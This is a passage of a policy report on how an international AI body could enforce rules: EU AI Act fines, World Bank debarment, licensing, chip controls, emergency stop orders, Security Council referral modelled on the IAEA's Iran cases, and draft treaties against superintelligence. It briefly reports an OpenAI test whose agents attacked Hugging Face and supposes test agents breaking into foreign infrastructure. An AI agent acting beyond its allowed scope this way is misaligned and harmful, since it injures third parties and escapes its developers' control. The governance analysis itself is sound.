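If a censured developer still does not correct a breach, the next sanction has to be a fine, exclusion from a market or an order to stop work. Member states can vote for any of these, but someone with legal authority over the developer then has to collect the fine, keep the developer out of the market or have the model switched off. A few bodies already sanction companies directly. The European Commission's power to do so comes from legislation, the World Bank's from its control of money, and the International Seabed Authority's from contracts for a resource that companies want.

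### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model and, if asked, to its source code.

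Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring a request is a ground for a fine under *Article 101*. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. Because the 3 per cent limit is based on the previous year, it amounts to only 1 per cent of current turnover for a developer whose turnover has tripled since then.

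Two features of Article 101 are worth copying, whether or not fines of this size deter anyone. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence without showing that anyone intended the harm, which suits cases like the July attack on Hugging Face. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, without proving that the model is dangerous.

The developer sees the preliminary findings and can reply before the Commission decides. It can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of an increase gives a company some reason not to appeal merely to gain time. A more detailed regulation took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists its contents, which include access to the case file, the protection of confidential information and time limits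 for bringing a case.

If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can also settle the matter by making them binding. A settlement gives inspectors a specific list to check, as a safety plan filed in advance does, but officials who are short of time may accept commitments that are too weak.

An international body would find the EU's power to collect fines the hardest part of its system to reproduce. Under the EU's founding treaties, national courts enforce the Commission's fines, so a company that refuses to pay can lose the money in its bank accounts in Dublin or Paris. An AI treaty would need a clause requiring members' courts to do the same. A contract with an arbitration clause is a partial substitute, because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards. A judge can still refuse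 on limited grounds such as public policy, and a developer might argue that a private contract cannot impose what amounts to a public punishment.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office has few people for this work. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts its total staff at about 145, with about 35 supervising the most capable models, and cites a researcher's estimate that the job will probably take more than 150. Other reports put the supervising team at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but the numbers are so close that these may be the same team. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and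 EU salary scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, so his date is probably more reliable. The Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

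On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information. She told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

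Some news reports called this an investigation. Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, which suggests that the Commission had not formally opened one by early November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to take every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. Three months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court. But OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack before the Commission's powers began, so the Commission did not first have to find out who did it.

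The Commission has to settle whether the Act applied. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, a laboratory could run a dangerous test without breaching the Act as long as the model stayed in the test environment. A treaty could avoid the dispute by naming training, testing and internal use among the activities it covers.

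The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. In July, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the bloc would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports his reaction and an appeal from researchers and campaigners to use the new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. An international body could spread the political backlash from a fine over more governments, but each would still have to be willing to accept its share.

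### How the World Bank excludes companies

The World Bank lends governments money for roads, power stations and other projects, and companies compete for the contracts. The Bank can bar a company that bribes an official or lies in a bid from future contracts, which it calls *debarment*. A case goes through these steps:

1. The Bank's investigators send their evidence to the Chief Suspension and Debarment Officer, who did not take part in the investigation. The officer asks whether it is more likely than not that the company engaged in fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction.
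2. If so, the officer notifies the company, recommends a sanction and usually suspends it from new contracts immediately. The company can send the officer a written explanation within 30 days.
3. The company has 90 days to appeal to the Sanctions Board, whose seven members come from outside the Bank. The Board considers the case afresh, can hold a hearing, and makes a final decision. If the company does not appeal, the recommended sanction takes effect.
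4. In the standard case, the company is excluded for at least three years and stays excluded until it meets set conditions, such as running a proper anti-corruption programme. A compliance officer at the Bank decides whether it has done so.
5. Four other lenders, the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, generally apply any public debarment of more than a year to their own projects under an agreement of 2010.

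The Bank can do all this without a court because its loan agreements oblige borrowing governments to follow its procurement rules. In 2013 it debarred the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin Inc. and more than 100 affiliates for ten years, under a settlement over a bridge project in Bangladesh that allowed release after eight years for good conduct. Canadian prosecutors charged individuals, including former executives, over the same project, but the case collapsed in 2017 after a judge excluded wiretap evidence. The Bank could act on a lower standard of proof because it was only refusing to do business with a company. Critics could reasonably object that ten years without contracts is a heavy penalty to impose on that standard.

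An AI body would have no loans to withhold, but its members buy AI for tax offices, hospitals and armies. They could agree in advance to exclude any developer the body debars from all new public contracts in their countries. Because the exclusion would be automatic, each government would not have to build its own case, and the developer's home state would find it harder to single out one of them for retaliation. Existing contracts could continue, as at the World Bank, so that hospitals would not suddenly lose their software.

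The effect would depend on how much a developer sells to those governments, and could be small for a company with hundreds of millions of private users. Debarment would be more useful as a first serious sanction than as a last resort. Conditional release from debarment is also worth adopting, because a developer's return then depends on whether it has changed its conduct.

### The Seabed Authority and a company that found another route

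The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company that wants to explore there needs a contract with the Authority and a member state as its sponsor. The sponsor must pass laws and supervise the company, and it can be liable for damage if it fails to do so. A sponsor that has taken all reasonable measures does not have to pay for the company's wrongdoing.

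The Authority can enforce its contract with a company directly, and the sponsor can enforce its own law against the company. Annex III of the Convention lets the Authority impose fines in proportion to a violation, and suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations that continue despite warnings. The Authority must first give the company a reasonable chance to use its legal remedies, but its Council can order operations to stop at once to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An AI body would need much the same exception.

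The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but the Authority had spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. In April 2025 the company put the arrangement under strain when its American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 American law. The United States has never joined the Convention, and President Trump had just signed an order to speed up such permits. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could lawfully authorise mining there outside the Convention. In July the Council asked the Authority's legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

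The Authority could threaten its contracts with the other subsidiaries, but the American subsidiary had none. An AI developer could likewise sign the body's terms through one company and train its next model through another. A contract should therefore bind the whole corporate group, as the World Bank's settlement with SNC-Lavalin did.

Members also have some influence over the businesses that a departing company relies on. The Metals Company's main offshore partner is Swiss, and the company planned to process minerals in Japan. Both countries belong to the Authority, so their governments could act against mining that lacked its approval, if they chose to. A frontier developer similarly depends on data-centre operators, chip suppliers and large customers abroad. But if the developer's home state offers a licence on easier terms, the body must rely on other governments, which may be reluctant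 to quarrel with that state. Slow rule-making also gives even a law-abiding company an excuse to leave.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that the international body should assess governments and leave them to regulate companies. Their International AI Organization would certify countries that had adopted the common safety standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contained AI from uncertified countries or had such AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

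Aviation already works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether countries meet the agency's standards, and can prohibit airlines from countries that don't from operating in the United States. In shipping, ports can similarly refuse or detain vessels from countries that fall short.

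To stop members from leaving enforcement to others, Trager and colleagues also propose certifying a country only if it writes the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish an offender, but these restrictions would apply by default unless governments agreed to change the rules. The ozone treaty, which also restricted trade with non-members, is the usual evidence that such measures can work. The drawback is that founding members would have to commit to more at the outset. If a country with a large market later left, others might follow, and the system could weaken or collapse.

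Certification helps with secrecy and cost. Domestic regulators would deal with the laboratories, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn how a model works. A small country without experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, while its own courts imposed the penalties.

The penalty is blunt, however. If one American developer broke the rules and Washington failed to act, every American developer would lose access to certified markets, including those that had followed the rules. So would foreign manufacturers that had used American AI to design a part or write code. Customs officers would struggle to trace such use, because inspecting a finished car would not show which model its engineers had used. A ban on selling the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce.

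The threat is also strongest against the countries that matter least. Certified governments could easily do without AI from a small country that had set itself up as a refuge for careless developers, and preventing such refuges would be useful. But refusing everything that contained American or Chinese AI would hurt those governments at least as much as the target. Drafters could narrow the sanction by letting the organisation suspend certification for one company or class of models, and withdraw it from the whole country only if the government kept protecting the offender.

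### Licences, chips and computing power

Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries should require separate licences for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These thresholds date from 2023 and would need regular revision.

National regulators would withdraw the licences. They could begin with the licence for a single model, which would leave the company's other products unaffected. Withdrawing the company's own licence would stop all its frontier work, perhaps including repairs that investigators had demanded, so any withdrawal should allow those repairs to continue. Neither step would recover a model whose weights the company had already published, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

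The data centre licence does the most to make the other licences enforceable. An operator that rented chips to an unlicensed developer would risk its own licence, so it would have a reason to check its customers, much as banks check customers from countries on the grey list. It could cut off an offender within hours. But some developers run their own data centres, and several large cloud companies have invested in the developers they host, so they would lose money by cutting them off.

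Governments can also stop a developer from buying more chips. Very few companies can design and make the most advanced ones, so a few governments could do this through export controls. The controls would work slowly, limiting the developer's next model more than its present one, because the chips it already owns will keep working for years. They would also do little against an American developer unless the US government took part, since American companies design most of the chips. The Dutch government could in theory restrict sales of the Dutch company ASML's machines, which chip factories need, but this would hurt every buyer of advanced chips, not only the developer being punished.

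| Sanction | Who would carry it out | When the developer feels it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Courts where the developer has assets | After appeals, often years later | Few others, unless prices rise |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Members' purchasing agencies | At the next tender | Public services that need a replacement |
| Ban on sales in members' markets | Members' market regulators | Within weeks or months | Customers in those markets |
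| Loss of certification for a country | Members' customs and market regulators | Within months | All developers and many exporters in that country |
| Withdrawal of a licence | Usually the home state's regulator | Days to months | Users of the licensed models |
| Denial of new chips | Governments that control chip exports | When the developer next needs to expand | Chip makers, and other buyers if the denial is broad |
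| Denial of rented computing power | Data-centre operators, under national law | Within hours or days | Users of any model running there |

The times are rough estimates, and a court could suspend several of these measures during an appeal.

### Orders to stop

These sanctions punish past conduct or pressure a developer to change. An order to stop is meant to prevent harm that may be hours away, so officials have to issue it before they know all the facts.

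The US directive of June 2026 shows how quickly a home state can act. Dagens PS describes it as an export restriction, imposed over a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government had the legal power to give the order, which applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no technical means of cutting off only those users, so American users also lost access to the two models affected for the full 18 days.

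In November, California's expert panel recommended letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous. Jefferson Public Radio reported that officials could use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The panel also wanted large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. California would have authority over the developers based there, but the recommendation still needs a law to take effect. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature.

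Waiting for a refusal reduces unnecessary orders, but it would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. If an authority that could act on near misses had received a report on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its security incident, it could have ordered the company not to resume the test until its monitoring worked.

Such an order would also have deprived the public of almost nothing, since the test served no customers. Suppose a danger is real with probability *q*, an order would prevent harm of *h* per day if it is real, and users would lose benefits worth *c* per day under the order. The order is worth giving when *q* is greater than *c*/*h*. If the daily loss to users is a twentieth of the harm prevented, any chance of danger above 5 per cent is enough. *c* is close to zero for an internal test, so officials can act on slight evidence,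 but it may be very large for a model that hospitals and businesses use every day. *h* may be small if attackers can quickly switch to a rival's model.

These quantities are hard to estimate in an emergency, and officials who fear blame for a disaster will tend to overestimate the danger. To limit the damage from their mistakes, the law should require a court or independent panel to review the order within days, and require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that would contain the danger.

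Early review matters because users lose more each day a mistaken order lasts. They lose 18 × *c* if an unfounded order lasts 18 days, but only 3 × *c* if a judge lifts it after three. A 30-day limit on emergency orders would not have shortened the June shutdown, so an AI treaty also needs a hearing in the first week. The order should stay in force until the hearing, because if an appeal suspended it automatically, a developer could keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. Judges would need access to secret evidence and independent technical advisers, and they may still defer to officials who warn of a catastrophe.

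The least restrictive measure might be to cut off agents' access to the internet, block one function, suspend particular accounts or stop a training run. A full shutdown would be lawful only if none of these would work. But officials can choose a partial measure only if the developer has built one. The developers' shutdown promise in the Paris Call does not cover partial measures, so an international standard should also require a working way to restrict a model by function, type of user and country, with regular drills. Users can evade restrictions by country by disguising their location, and checking nationality would require developers to collect identity documents from people who have done nothing wrong.

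Some justified orders would still harm innocent users. The rules could require a few hours' notice to hospitals, emergency services and similar users when the danger allows it, or let them keep a limited version. Compensation would help with mistaken orders. In English courts, a claimant who wants an urgent injunction usually has to promise to pay the other side's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. An AI body could make a similar promise and pay from the levy on developers, though a large bill might make it too cautious to issue the next order. Capping payments, and paying users before the developer, would keep that risk manageable.

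## Referral to heads of state and the Security Council

A developer can ignore a censure or a fine if its home state protects it. The body can then refer the case to a higher political authority, such as heads of state or the UN Security Council. The body has no force of its own, so it hands its evidence to people who control export licences, customs services, intelligence agencies and armies. A president or prime minister can also overrule a ministry that is shielding a national company.

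| What the rules must settle | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a referral | An uncorrected breach, refused access, or a model that crosses a capability threshold | Experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Whether it needs a vote | A vote, no vote, or no vote unless members stop it | Allies can delay a vote, but automatic referral may send leaders trivial cases |
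| Who receives it | The Security Council, all members' leaders, or the leaders of the states involved | The recipients with the most power may be protecting the offender |
| How soon they must answer | A fixed number of days, a "reasonable time", or no limit | Leaders dislike deadlines that others set for them |
| What happens if they do nothing | The case lapses, returns to the agenda, or activates a sanction agreed in advance | A sanction that nobody chose may have few defenders |

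The Security Council can require every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. But the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, can each veto such a decision. The Council could therefore act against a third country that sheltered a reckless developer, but hardly ever against the United States or China.

A meeting of members' leaders need not give anyone a veto, though it can bind only the states that joined the treaty. Leaders also negotiate many issues at once. When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they discussed AI safety alongside trade, drugs, illegal migration, fraud and Taiwan, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced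 chips, a move Beijing opposed. Leaders in such a meeting might overlook a breach in return for a concession on tariffs. The rules can limit this by letting leaders choose the response to a breach but not change the finding that it occurred.

### The nuclear agency's procedure

The best-documented referral procedure is in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Agency's director general, who passes the report to the board.
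2. If the board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
3. The board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

The Statute says the board "shall" report a case, but the Statute sets no deadline. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the board can take the later steps one after another or all together. In both 2005 and 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance but deferred the report to the Security Council to a later meeting. The delay gave Iran a chance to cooperate and diplomats something to bargain with. It also meant Iran's opponents had to win two votes.

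An international body can report a case to the Security Council without seeking punishment. In December 2003 Libya disclosed a secret nuclear weapons programme and agreed to dismantle it. The following March the IAEA's board found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised the country's cooperation and reported the case to the Council for information only. An AI body could do the same for a government that reported and corrected its own failure, so that the government was treated differently from one that concealed a failure.

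The board decides whether a state has broken its agreement with the Agency, but the Council can impose sanctions only if it decides that there is a threat to international peace. Even a well-proven breach may therefore bring no sanctions if enough Council members think it harmless or prefer to negotiate.

### How long referral has taken

| Case | Finding or notice | Report to the Security Council | UN sanctions | Time taken |
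|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 12 February 2003 | The same day | 14 October 2006 | 44 months from finding to sanctions |
| Iran, first finding | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 23 December 2006 | 15 months from finding to sanctions |
| Iran, "snapback" | 28 August 2025 | Notice went directly to the Council | 27 September 2025 | 30 days from notice to sanctions |
| Iran, second finding | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | Already restored by the snapback | 15 months from finding to report |

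North Korea had expelled the Agency's inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) before the board referred it to the Security Council. The board acted quickly, but China preferred talks and opposed sanctions despite the inspectors' report. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, persuaded China to support sanctions, and the Council adopted its main ones five days after the test.

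In Iran's first case, the Council first issued a statement in March 2006 asking Iran to stop enriching uranium. In July it made this a binding demand with a deadline of 31 August, and it imposed sanctions in December after Iran refused. This gradual approach kept the support of Russia and China, and the December vote was unanimous, but it also gave Iran most of a year to continue enriching.

### Snapback

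The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore agreed that any participant in the deal could notify the Council of serious non-performance, and that the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could make sure the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

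France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the resolution failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other measures, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

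Restoring the sanctions was easier than getting every government to apply them. Russia and China hold that the snapback was invalid and that all the sanctions ended in October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal expired. The committee meant to oversee the sanctions did not meet in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). It still had no chair in September 2026, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 Council members supported. The British ambassador said afterwards that the sanctions themselves remained binding on every UN member, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported.

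The negotiators had protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but not the appointments and mandates needed to supervise them. They also had not said who would rule on whether a notice was valid. This had already caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal and most Council members answered that it no longer had the right. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by stating who may give notice, letting a standing tribunal decide any challenge within days, and appointing the monitors in advance.

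An AI body could best use snapback as a suspended sentence. Members would adopt a heavy sanction by the double majority that such sanctions require, then suspend it while the offender made an agreed list of corrections. If investigators found that the offender had broken the agreement, the sanction would return after 30 days unless members voted to keep it suspended. Members would have little reason to be surprised by its return, because the majority would already have accepted that sanction for that offender.

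### After the finding of June 2025

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attack soon afterwards. Iran then reduced its cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

The board spent the next 15 months repeating its demands. In November 2025 the resolution's sponsors told the board that Iran must provide access and answers "without delay" (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the board expressed deep regret that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous 12 months (IAEA, 2026). It voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, more than six months into a wider war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

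The next day, Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow sanctions to be reimposed "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026) that by 27 October the Council had met on the referral despite Russian and Chinese objections.

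The strikes came a day after the finding, but Israel must have prepared them before the vote, because no air force plans a campaign of that size overnight. The finding may have affected the timing or given Israel a better public justification. It is not clear from the dates whether Israel would have attacked without it.

They also cannot show that the finding made Iran less cooperative, because the bombing happened before anyone could observe how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported the argument that inspections were impossible during a war anyway. An American diplomat rejected it, pointing out that the Agency's inspectors had kept working in Ukraine. Her comparison is fair on safety, but Iran had reason to suspect that information from inspectors would help someone bomb the sites they visited, a suspicion Ukraine did not have.

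The Agency lost information about Iran's enriched uranium, though the cause is less clear. Before the strikes, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. By September 2026 it did not know how much had survived, though it believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor.

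### Fifteen months at the pace of AI

An AI body that took 15 months to move from a finding to a sanction would probably punish developers over models they had already replaced. One measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, at a 50 per cent success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80 per cent success rate.

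If the doubling time is *d* and the delay is *t*, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Over 15 months, it grows about 12-fold on the slower estimate and about 35-fold on the faster one. Over the 30 days of a snapback, it grows by 18 to 26 per cent.

The trend behind these figures is uncertain. METR later revised some recent results downwards by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A system's danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. But even if the doubling time were twice the slower estimate, task length would more than triple in 15 months.

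A referral should therefore concern the developer's conduct and cover any later model with the same fault. It also needs much shorter deadlines than the IAEA uses. For example, investigators could send the file to members' leaders within a week of a missed final deadline for correction, unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop them. The home state would owe a written answer within 14 days, and leaders would have to meet within 30. If the leaders did not meet, any suspended sanction would return. If no sanction had been suspended, the body would publish the names of the governments that had not attended and hold a vote on a sanction. Emergency orders would stay in force in the meantime, as long as members renewed them as the rules required.

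### Calling a meeting before there is a breach

The Call for Control proposes an institution that can convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the statement on the Finnish president's website. This kind of referral would not require an accusation, so governments might use it more readily than they have used challenge inspections.

The signatories do not say who decides that a model has crossed a threshold or what the assembled states could do. The developer will usually know first, from its own tests, so the rules would need to require it to notify the institution before releasing the model or using it widely internally. Leaders would also need a specific decision to make when they met, such as whether to require independent tests before release. Otherwise the developer could continue as planned after the meeting.

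The United States and China have created a more modest link. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel for incidents involving "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the channel the next day but called it a channel for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts). The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

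Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants the US and Chinese governments to be able to alert each other quickly when a model from their own country is involved in a serious incident. But neither government has said publicly who would answer an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

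Even without sanctions, the channel is important because a quick call could prevent retaliation over an accident. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test, the Chinese government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, said it was unclear how either government would reassure the other then.

Neither government has agreed to accept a finding by anyone else, so the channel is not a system of accountability. An international body could ask to use it to deliver urgent notices to both capitals at once. The body would also need the two governments' duties in writing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written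 statement from the talks included this. If one side later broke such a promise, the other would struggle to prove its terms.

### What states may do in response

Leaders who receive a referral can take some measures without the Security Council's permission. Any state may respond to a breach with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing visas to officials or cancelling a summit. International lawyers call this *retorsion*, and it needs no special justification.

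A state can go further with a *countermeasure*, an act that would normally break its own obligations but is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. In 1978, for example, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying to Paris with a change to a smaller plane in London. The United States threatened to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles, even though an aviation agreement allowed them. An arbitration tribunal accepted that the United States could respond this way because the threatened loss to Air France was not clearly out of proportion to Pan Am's.

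In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, set out the main conditions for countermeasures. The responding state must first ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, so it must end once the offender complies. It cannot include force or violate basic human rights.

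Countermeasures would be difficult to use in AI cases for three reasons. First, they apply between states, and a government is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so the body would have to find that the home state had broken a duty of its own, such as a promise to supervise its developers. Second, the body could not find such a breach if the home state never joined the treaty, because that state would have made no such promise. Third, the Commission left open whether a state that has suffered no injury may take countermeasures on behalf of others.

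A treaty can remove the last difficulty by declaring that a serious breach injures every member. It could also list permitted responses in advance, such as suspending chip exports to the offending state or closing markets to its developers. Members would then be carrying out the treaty and would have less need to argue about whether each response was lawful. Against a non-member, they would still have to rely mainly on retorsion and any trade restrictions their other agreements allowed.

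### The draft agreements against superintelligence

Some campaigners want a treaty that stops anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They believe such AI could cause human extinction, so their drafts propose much heavier enforcement than the official statements of 2026 do.

In *Persuasion*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, suggests that states in such an agreement could deter outsiders through export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt other countries' projects. The two powers would start as the only members of its executive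 council. They could agree to put pressure on a third country, but it is hard to see how the council would discipline either of them. If one cheated, the other's main remedy would be to abandon the agreement.

The most detailed clauses are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. The draft is offered as an illustration and disclaims expertise in international law. Under Article XI, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. By majority vote, the council can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions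 or recommend "protective actions".

Article XII defines protective actions to include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. States may use them only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that takes protective action must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

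The short deadlines in Article XI would be useful in almost any AI treaty. Article XII has a serious weakness, because it lets a single member decide that the evidence is credible and attack. The council reviews the action only afterwards, when a mistake could already have started a war. The draft does not require a neutral body to confirm the evidence first, even when there is time.

Its legal basis is also doubtful. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and on the argument that the speed of the threat may require action in advance. Many governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The draft also covers states that never joined, and members cannot waive another country's protection under the Charter.

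Under Article XV, a member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and after leaving it remains exposed to protective actions. The NPT uses similar wording about extraordinary events but requires only three months' notice and no surrender of equipment, so North Korea could leave with a reactor and knowledge it had acquired as a member. Article XV would close that gap if members complied, but a government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse to give up its chips, and other states would again have to decide whether to use force.

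### Whether enforcement deters or provokes

Iran's record supports both sides of this argument. In October 2003, facing a possible referral, it agreed to suspend enrichment and admit inspectors at short notice. After the board voted to report it in February 2006, it ended those voluntary inspections and went ahead with enrichment. Iran may have responded better to the threat of referral than to referral itself, although in 2003 there were also American troops across the border in Iraq. After a decade of sanctions, Iran accepted the limits of the 2015 deal, but by then it had installed thousands of centrifuges. American and European sanctions on its oil and banks had also probably hurt it more than the UN sanctions had.

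After the latest referral, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the NPT in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported later that month that withdrawal bills were already registered, but that the country's leaders had not decided to leave. Iran had also threatened to leave over military attacks, so the referral is at most one of several causes.

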